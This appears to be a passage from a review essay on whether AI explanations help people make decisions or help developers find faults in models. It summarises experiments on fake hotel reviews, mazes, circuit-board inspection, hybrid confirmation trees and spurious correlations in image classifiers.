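The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's decisions do not already reflect. To estimate it, researchers collect decisions from people who have no explanation. They then calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would score with all the inputs, and subtract how well she would score if she saw only those decisions. The behavioural value is real people's score with the explanation minus their score without it, which is the added value that experiments with an AI-only condition measure.

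Suppose a doctor who sees the scan and the AI's prediction recognises two-thirds of the high-risk patients and orders biopsies only for them. If she also sees a heat map, she recognises three-quarters.

| Decision-maker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Orders no biopsies | 0.50 |
| Doctor with the scan and prediction | 0.58 |
| The same doctor with a heat map as well | 0.59 |
| Ideal reader of the scan | 0.62 |

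An ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctor's original choices could not improve on 0.58, because the patients the doctor chose not to biopsy have an average risk of 0.15, which is too low to justify a biopsy. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.62 − 0.58 = 0.04. The behavioural value is 0.01, so the heat map achieved a quarter of the possible improvement.

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* recommends calculating these values in order. If the theoretical value is small, the task can't show whether explanations work. If it is large, the next step is to collect some unaided decisions from the intended users and estimate the human-complementary value. The explanation is worth testing on people only if that value is also large. Like the simulated user evaluation that Chen and Talwalkar propose, the first step requires no human participants, only past cases with known outcomes.

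A low human-complementary value is a weaker reason to abandon an explanation than it may seem, because it measures the information in people's decisions, not how well they use it. For example, a confused doctor who orders biopsies for all the low-risk patients and none of the high-risk ones would score 0.18. An ideal decision-maker who saw her choices would reverse them and score 0.62, so the human-complementary value is zero. Yet an explanation that corrected her mistake would add 0.44 to her score, more than the theoretical value of 0.12. Guo and colleagues accept that people who do worse than the best fixed choice can gain more than the theoretical value, but they regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people how common the disease is would help them too.

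The calculation also assumes that the utility function includes everything that matters. A reader of *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made the applicant's job less secure. The officer might approve the loan anyway. If the utility function counts only repayments, the explanation lowers the decision's score, though the officer may be right that approving the loan is fairer. The author agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover such cases.

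### Spotting fake hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues used the three values to reinterpret two well-known experiments. The first came from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers invented the fake ones. The AI classified each review by giving every word a weight and adding the weights, and it classified 87 per cent of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews after practising on three.

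| What people saw with the review | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 |
| AI's prediction (AI-only) | 61.9 |
| Prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7 |
| Prediction and heat map | 72.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6 |

The heat map shaded the ten words with the largest weights, in darker blue for larger weights. Adding it to the prediction raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, one of the larger benefits in the research on explanations. But people would have scored 87 per cent by accepting every prediction, and a single sentence about the AI's accuracy helped at least as much as the heat map.

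Lai and Tan also showed one group a random heat map, which shaded the same number of words without regard to their weights. Guo and colleagues estimate that the real heat map raised accuracy by 0.10 (interval 0.07 to 0.13), similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and the random heat map by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). About seven-tenths of the real heat map's benefit could therefore have come from having some words shaded, regardless of which ones. The remaining 0.03 could be due to chance, given the intervals.

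The random heat map carried no information about whether a review was fake. It apparently helped by making people agree with the AI more often. Workers shown the random heat map agreed with 73.4 per cent of the predictions, while workers shown the real one agreed with 78.7 per cent. Lai and Tan take this difference as a sign that people learned something from the real heat map, beyond a placebo effect.

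Their figures give little support to that view. Agreement counts every prediction that people followed, while accuracy counts the right ones they followed and the wrong ones they rejected, so we can use both figures to work out how often people followed each kind. With the real heat map, people followed about 79 per cent of the right predictions and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. With the random one, they followed roughly 74 and 67 per cent. The real heat map seems to have increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. The estimates for wrong predictions are imprecise, because only about 200 of the 1,600 judgements in each condition involved one. Still, there is no sign that the real heat map helped people catch the AI's mistakes. It would have been hard to use that way, because the shading did not show whether a word pointed towards "fake" or "genuine".

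Other details had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan falsely told people that the AI was about 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, people trusted it more than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that this meant it was right 5 times out of 10.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss, which helps describe what the random heat map may have done. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree about 20 reviews, and the AI is right about 15 of them. An ideal judge who could tell which 15 would get all 20 right. Someone who follows the AI on 10 reviews picked at random gets about 10 right. Five of the 10 lost answers come from following the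 AI too seldom, since even an ideal judge who could follow it only 10 times would get 15 right. The other five come from following it on the wrong reviews. If a random heat map persuades this person to follow the AI every time, their score rises from about 10 to 15, although they are no better at recognising bad advice.

Without the random heat map, an experimenter would have attributed the whole gain of 0.10 to the weights. The increased agreement helped only because the AI was much better at the task than the workers.

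The workers' weakness is also why there was so much to gain. Guo and colleagues estimate that without explanations, the workers' decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value of about 0.5. That left roughly 0.4 to gain, and the heat map provided about a quarter of it.

These ceilings are uncertain. Every review is different, so a program that memorised each one would appear to judge them all perfectly. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar reviews and checked that the groups predicted the answers for reviews the program had not seen. But grouping can discard details that a person might notice. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a guaranteed upper limit only if people see the same simplified information. Lai and Tan's workers had read the full reviews, so the limit is not guaranteed for them.

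### When the AI is no better than the people

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier experiments had found benefits from explanations when the AI was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with the AI. They therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people.

They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two of them, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI judged 84 per cent of the reviews correctly, and people in pilot studies judged 85 to 87 per cent correctly. The third task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI was right 65 per cent of the time and people 67 per cent. Each condition had about 100 participants, who each judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions. After each answer they learned whether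 it was right, and they earned bonuses for accuracy.

The AI-only condition showed the AI's answer and its confidence. For reviews, the other groups also saw one of these explanations:

- highlights on the words that supported the AI's answer;
- highlights for both possible answers;
- adaptive highlights, which supported both answers only when the AI was less confident;
- adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand.

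Even without explanations, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, which is called human–AI synergy. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. With highlights explaining the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which was not a significant difference. The other two tasks also showed synergy, and explanations again made no significant difference. Guo and colleagues' estimates for the reviews are all close to zero.

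| Explanation | Gain on book reviews (95% interval) | Gain on beer reviews (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights for the AI's answer | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Highlights for both answers | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |
| Adaptive highlights | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Adaptive highlights chosen by hand | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |

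Bansal and colleagues found that on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Marusich and colleagues later found that a language model's explanations similarly made people rely more on wrong predictions. On book reviews, however, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting the words that supported the AI's answer seemed to help people when the answer was wrong. They suggest that most readers could easily spot the AI's mistakes on books and may have learned to ignore it.

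Feedback didn't make the explanations useful here, although Berger and colleagues had hoped it would. Better explanations, in the form of hand-picked highlights, didn't make people more accurate either, but more people found the AI useful with them (70 per cent on beer reviews, compared with 57 per cent in the AI-only condition). Some participants said they used highlights to skim the reviews, a benefit that wouldn't show up in their accuracy.

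Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted these results. They estimate that nearly all the explanations contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. Highlighting "delicious" in a beer review, for example, adds little to what readers can see for themselves. This is a plausible reason for the difference between the two experiments, since most people can recognise a positive review but few can recognise a fake one.

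This is not yet strong evidence for the framework. Guo and colleagues made their prediction after the results were known. The prediction also relies on the information in the explanation, whereas they argue elsewhere that an explanation can help by drawing out information that people had overlooked in the inputs. The two experiments also differed in how accurate the AI was relative to people. It was far better than people at spotting fake reviews and about equal to them at judging sentiment. Agreeing with the AI more often would therefore raise accuracy on fake reviews but not on sentiment, even if no one learned anything from the explanations.

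### Testing the idea in advance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, tested the idea of complementary information directly in an experiment whose plan they published beforehand. They asked 421 online participants to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's help. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers relabelled two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their numbers so that people couldn't interpret them.

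One AI used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both were about equally accurate, with average errors of roughly 14 per cent. One group of participants saw only the AI's price, a second also saw SHAP scores, and a third saw SHAP scores with highlights. The researchers had already collected price estimates from other people, and the highlights marked the facts that gave the AI the most information missing from those estimates.

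With the AI that used all six facts, people's average error fell by 5.96 percentage points when they saw only its price estimate and by 5.88 when they also saw SHAP scores, so the ordinary explanation added nothing. With highlights as well, it fell by 6.94 points, a clear improvement of about one point. With the other AI, which had less to offer, the error fell by only 5.31 points in the group with highlights. The average across that AI's three groups was 5.96, so the highlights may have made its help less effective.

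The result supports the idea that explanations should focus on what people don't already know. But the researchers created that gap by disguising two of the facts, and in real work it would be much harder to find out what people are missing. Participants also read on the screen that the highlights marked information that would complement their own. They could have moved closer to the AI's price because of that message alone, and the study didn't test this by showing another group random highlights.

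## Why do people misuse explanations, and what helps them use them well?

In many experiments, people were more likely to agree with an AI when it explained its answers, whether or not those answers were right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that few people study each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead, they form a general opinion of the AI, and an AI that gives reasons seems more competent. If so, the content of an explanation hardly matters, which would help explain why random heat maps have sometimes worked about as well as real ones.

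In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing an AI's answer, and then an explanation, affects people's accuracy and confidence. (The comparison of probabilities with fluent explanations described earlier is from the same paper.) They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, which involve choosing the picture that completes a pattern. Participants answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation, either a heat map or a language model's rationale.

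| Stage | Correct (%) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0 | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8 | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Everyone saw the explanation last and nobody saw a placebo, so they may have grown more confident simply because they were considering the same puzzle for the third time. They had also committed to an answer twice already, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A follow-up with 100 people avoided both problems by giving each group a single kind of help. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, and the differences could easily be due to chance. With only 20 people in each group, though, the follow-up could have missed a sizeable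 benefit.

### When checking costs too much

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a sensible choice about effort. Someone given an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task herself, or use the explanation to check it. Checking is attractive only if it takes much less work than doing the task. Suppose an AI estimates the calories in a meal and explains its estimate by listing the calories in each ingredient. To check the list, she would have to estimate the calories in every ingredient herself, which is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

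They tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. Each maze had four possible exits, but only one led out. The AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced the route could find the mistake.

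In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), people accepted wrong answers about equally often with and without the route. There was no clear difference in medium mazes (25 by 25) either. But in large mazes (50 by 50), which take a lot of work to solve, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

Written directions ("left, up, right" and so on) contained the same information but were much harder to follow, and people who had them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. This counts against the idea that any explanation makes an AI look more competent, because the directions should then have made people accept more wrong answers. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, so some of the overreliance in experiments with online workers may come from having little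 reason to make an effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version that turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version ever accepted a wrong answer, but the software was marking the AI's mistakes for them. If a bank's software could detect its own wrong predictions, the bank would correct them before an officer saw them.

The basic result for large mazes is solid, because a separate experiment with 114 people repeated it. The comparisons with written directions and blue routes are weaker. The researchers recruited those groups later and compared them with participants from the first experiment, instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time. Mazes are also unusual in that a route through a wall proves that the AI has made a mistake, while a loan officer never sees such conclusive evidence of an error.

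### What people already believe

People who do read an explanation have to judge it by what they already know. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they used an AI to judge people's incomes from a table of facts and to classify short biographies. Participants overrode the AI because they had a strong hunch about the answer before considering the AI's, because they noticed that the explanation gave weight to something they thought irrelevant, or because they felt that an AI would get that sort of case wrong.

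People who saw feature attributions made no better decisions than people working alone, and they followed too many of the AI's wrong predictions. People did better when the AI showed two similar past cases, with its prediction and the true answer for each. They were then more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that similar cases interfered less with people's own thinking and gave them facts for forming new hunches. People could also see from the cases when the AI was unreliable on examples like the one they were judging.

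These numbers are exploratory. The sample was small, and nearly three-quarters of the participants used AI tools often or considered themselves experts. Having to talk through every decision may also have made them think harder than usual. The true answers to past cases, like the loan officer's repayment records, could also have helped people who ignored the AI's predictions. Other researchers have found that attributions work better than examples, and Haag's pooled estimate for similar cases was too imprecise to show which works better.

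### Can the reader check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, develops the point about effort into a general theory. They argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They think it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation faithfully describes the model.

Fok and Weld's main example is also a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself, but if it draws the path, she can check it in seconds. Fok and Weld compare this to a family of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Even an AI that is usually wrong can be useful for such problems. Suppose it is right one time in ten, and anyone can tell at a glance when it is. A person who gets 80 per cent right alone would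 accept the AI's correct answers and get 80 per cent of the rest right, for a total of 82 per cent.

Small changes to the task can remove this advantage. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's choice doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

The same kind of explanation can therefore work for one question and fail for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence saying so in a reliable source, the reader can check the answer from that sentence alone. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the answer is wrong even though the highlighted reason is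 plausible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a reader who notices the bad reason still has to work out the answer herself.

Some answers can't be verified when the decision is made. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who follows the AI both times has relied on it appropriately once and overrelied on it once, even though she couldn't have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by whether people follow the AI when it can be expected to outperform them.

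To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five, and all five showed human–AI synergy. Only three of the other 24 showed synergy, and those three also showed it without the explanations. The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Synergy is also a much stricter test than added value, so they count the heat maps on hotel reviews as a failure even though accuracy rose by ten points.

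Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit in a setting where the theory predicts one. They gave 80 people questions from the American law school admission test, where a reader can check an argument against the text. They chose questions on which the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent of the questions right, and people who also saw its explanations got 72.5 per cent right. Unusually, the explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. People followed 89.2 per cent of the AI's right answers, up from 62.5 per cent, and corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong ones, up from 27.5 per cent.

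This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for errors corrected, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. The result is also hard to explain by verifiability alone. Another group saw explanations that human experts had written for the earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and scored only 55.5 per cent even though they could also check those explanations against the text.

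Guo and colleagues reject the theory. They argue that information can help people without showing whether a particular answer is right, because it can lead them to make better use of what they know. For example, a statement of the AI's overall accuracy is the same for every case, so people can't use it to check a particular answer, but they can learn from it that the AI is unreliable. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, such a statement helped at least as much as a heat map.

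The disagreement comes partly from different standards of success. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can raise accuracy by persuading people to follow an AI that is better than they are. But they are mainly interested in human–AI synergy, which also requires people to know when to disagree with the AI. No group in the hotel-review experiment came close to the AI's accuracy. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that only verifiable explanations are useful, but not the narrower claim about synergy.

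Even the narrower claim is probably too strong. Fok and Weld mention that experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. An explanation that taught beginners about this weakness could help them take better pictures than they or the camera would alone, even though it wouldn't verify any single exposure. Letting people verify the AI's answer seems to be the most dependable way for an explanation to help them catch mistakes, but it isn't the only way.

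### Making people think first

If people skip explanations because reading them is work, a designer can make them harder to skip. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their minds. In another, they had to click a button to see the AI's help. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

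The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, as in most systems, and some worked without AI. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
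|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals (%) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (%) | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (%) | – | 64 | 48 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected. But people who had never seen the AI's suggestions did far better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm done by the AI's wrong suggestions. Forcing also did not raise overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent without it, and this drop cancelled out most of the gain.

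People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them a little less, although those differences could be due to chance. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy hard thinking. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, it helped everyone about equally.

Everyone who had AI help in the experiment saw explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations become useful once people are made to think. Making people think might have worked just as well with suggestions alone. An experimenter could test this by giving half of each group suggestions without explanations.

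Efforts to improve how people rely on AI have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which the researchers' changes improved appropriate reliance, five in which the changes worsened it, and six with no explicit effect.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a replacement for systems that recommend an answer and then justify it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person chooses which possibilities to consider, and the system supplies the evidence for and against each without recommending one. A doctor who suspected pneumonia could ask what in the scan supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, then do the same for heart failure.

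Contrastive explanations, which Miller considers useful, compare one answer with another. A designer who knows which mistake people tend to make can aim the comparison at it. If most doctors would mistake a shadow for pneumonia, an explanation of why the AI suggests heart failure could focus on what distinguishes the two. Showing the paths to all three exits of a maze likewise lets people compare the options. But showing both sides is not enough by itself. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted words supporting each possible answer, people judged reviews no better.

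Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built an evaluative system using a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight of a fact *e* for a hypothesis *h* is

W = log [ P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the fact is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose 40 per cent of people who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10 per cent of people who repay. A missed payment then has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of default. If 50 per cent of defaulters and 80 per cent of repayers have steady jobs, a steady job has a weight of about −0.5. An officer considering an applicant with a missed payment and a steady job would see one strong point for default and a weaker point against it.

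In their experiments, people given this kind of evidence made more accurate decisions than either people given a recommendation or people given only an explanation. They relied on the AI less, but underreliance rose slightly compared with the group that saw recommendations, as one would expect when people have to reach the answer themselves.

The loan example shows why this can be difficult. If the two facts are otherwise unrelated, their weights add up to about 0.9 in favour of default. But if only 20 per cent of borrowers default, the applicant's risk is only 38 per cent. An officer who weighed only the points on the screen could easily refuse a person who would probably repay. A system that gives a predicted risk has already taken the rarity of defaults into account, while an evaluative system may leave that to the officer.

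Evaluative AI also takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that people may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. It considers evaluative AI best suited to experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller himself accepts that recommendations may work better when there are many decisions to make. A bank with 100,000 applications a year could reasonably keep its risk scores and use evaluative AI only for disputed cases.

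### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes not showing people the AI's advice. In its hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. This removes the need for an explanation, because nobody has to judge whether the AI is right about a particular case.

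If a person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the tree is right with probability

pq + p²(1 − q) + p(1 − p)q

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person must also be right. If people and AI are each right 80 per cent of the time, the tree is right about 90 per cent of the time. Real gains are smaller because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard.

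Berger and colleagues estimated those gains from ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions about skin cancer, fake videos, re-arrest and other subjects. They combined answers from people who had worked alone to work out what the tree would have decided, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points overall. The table uses their averages to show where the difference arises.

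| | Cases per 100 | Right when the person sees the advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21 | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13 | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| **All disagreements** | **34** | **17.5** | **21.0** |

People who had already made up their minds rarely changed them, even when the AI was right. A second person who had not already chosen an answer agreed with the AI's correct judgements twice as often, but also agreed with far more of its mistakes. The tree therefore helps only if the AI is usually right, and in these cases it was right 77 per cent of the time. An organisation that wants people mainly to catch the AI's errors would be worse off with the tree.

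On the same averages, someone who sided with the AI in every disagreement would also get 21 of the 34 right, without the cost of a second person. Results varied between datasets, and an organisation may have legal or ethical reasons to have a person approve each decision. Still, much of the tree's advantage seems to come from overcoming people's reluctance to accept good advice.

Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from the fake hotel reviews, which people judge barely better than chance, so a second person was little help.

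The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree used a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, while the people with advice worked alone. An organisation that could afford the extra labour could also give advised staff a second opinion. The researchers simulated the tree from existing answers, so nobody knows how people would behave in a real one. They might take less care if they knew that the AI and a colleague could catch their mistakes.

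### Heat maps on a production line

The best positive result for ordinary explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran two experiments with people doing their own jobs, and published their plans in advance. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

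Both experiments had a proper AI-only condition. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a fault or a lesion. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the suspicious areas.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
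| Defects or lesions found (%) | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Right predictions followed (%) | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions overruled (%) | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the factory (interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points in radiology (1.1 to 8.3). Decisions took no longer. On Haag's scale these are effects of roughly 1.0 and 0.5, far above the average effect. In the factory, the workers with heat maps did slightly better than the AI alone, which scored 95.6 per cent.

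The factory workers improved mainly because they followed more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues give this explanation for both groups, but the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heat maps, and they did not find more lesions. They improved by raising fewer false alarms, on about 23 per cent of the healthy scans instead of 32.

Both experiments also provide very little evidence about wrong predictions, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it made only five mistakes among the 200 boards and five among the 50 scans. With heat maps, the average factory worker judged about ten more boards correctly. Only half a board of that gain came from catching the AI's mistakes, and the rest came from accepting correct predictions. Workers who saw only the score found 23 of the 28 defective boards on average, although the score had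 flagged 26 of them. They presumably approved some flagged boards because they saw nothing wrong in the few seconds available.

A heat map solves that problem by showing where to look. A missing component is obvious once someone points to the gap, and checking one spot takes much less time than searching a whole board. Lay people recruited online gained 6.3 points from the same heat maps, nearly as much as the workers, so the benefit didn't depend on expert knowledge. But a radiologist who looks at the right place must still decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion, which may be why heat maps helped factory workers catch the AI's mistakes but didn't help radiologists catch them.

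The experiments don't show that anyone benefited from understanding the model. A plain circle around the suspected fault, from any source, might have worked as well as the heat maps, but no group saw one. No group saw random heat maps either, although those could hardly have directed workers to the missing components.

### Explanation or workflow?

The routes through the large mazes and the heat maps of the circuit boards pointed to something in the case itself, which people could check much faster than they could do the task unaided. The highlights that helped people match news summaries to articles worked in a similar way. The routes and heat maps were successful explanations, but their success depended on people having something visible to check.

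The other improvements came from changing the workflow. Cognitive forcing changes when people see the advice, and the hybrid confirmation tree hides it from them. Evaluative AI changes both the workflow and the information, so its success can't be credited to either alone.

Medical research also suggests that workflow matters. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, found that people did better with AI than without it in 76 of 87 comparisons. Explanations and statements of uncertainty were prominent in the systems and had both positive and negative effects. Software for detecting bleeding in the brain was one of the clearer successes, and it worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. Systems that often raised false alarms or fitted poorly into existing routines gave clinicians more work.

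A bank can't copy the factory directly, because no one can point to a future default in an application. Its officers could check a missed payment against the file, as in the earlier example, but they would have to rely on their own experience or trust the model's record to decide whether it justifies a refusal.

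## Do explanations help developers and auditors find faults in a model?

An engineer looking for faults in the bank's model can check a suspicion by changing an input and running the model again, so a bad explanation does much less harm to her work than to a loan officer's. If nine out of ten explanations are misleading, an officer who follows them will make bad decisions, while an engineer who checks ten will lose a few hours on nine and find a real fault from the tenth. She also has expert knowledge and days to work, and she cares more about how the model treats all applicants than about any one of them.

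Explanations are therefore more likely to help developers and auditors than loan officers. They helped people find faults in the original LIME experiments, but later experiments were harder.

### Faults that nobody suspects

One common fault comes from a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that goes with the right answer but has no real connection to it. Suppose a hospital that treats severe arthritis stamps its initials on every X-ray. A model trained on those images can learn to predict severe arthritis from the stamp instead of the knee. It will do well on test images from the same source and fail at a hospital that uses no stamp.

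In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave a model a fault by training it on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model could then sort pictures of the two backgrounds without animals with 97 per cent accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Feature attributions correctly highlighted the backgrounds.

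The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells models for identifying animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the model. With the three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

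Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify faulty models from the attributions. This conclusion is a little harsh, because with two of the attribution methods the typical tester leaned against selling the model that relied on backgrounds. Most testers also noticed that the attributions highlighted something unexpected, though some recommended the model anyway. The study had no comparison group that used the AI without attributions, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the attributions contributed.

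A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added that comparison and also varied whether people knew what to look for. The second change matters in practice because engineers rarely know in advance which shortcut a model has taken. One model for detecting hip fractures, for instance, turned out to rely on the type of scanner.

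The researchers began without human participants. They stamped a hospital's initials on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to sort X-rays by bone age. To check whether the model relied on the stamp, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. They called the model faulty if more than 85 per cent of its predictions switched to "pre-puberty".

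When an X-ray had a stamp, the attributions for the faulty model highlighted it, but an engineer would have struggled to use them. She would have had to pick X-rays with a stamp, because the others had nothing to highlight. The attributions also tended to highlight the stamp when the model was sound. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a map that marks only the stamp, the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model and 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound one. When the shortcut was a slight, hard-to-see blur in the background, the methods did not reliably reveal it even to someone who knew about it.

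The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a model for identifying dog breeds. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- a heat map;
- a concept score, which measures how much the output depends on a concept that someone has chosen to test, such as stripes;
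- the training images with the most influence on the prediction.

The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| With heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| With concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| With influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

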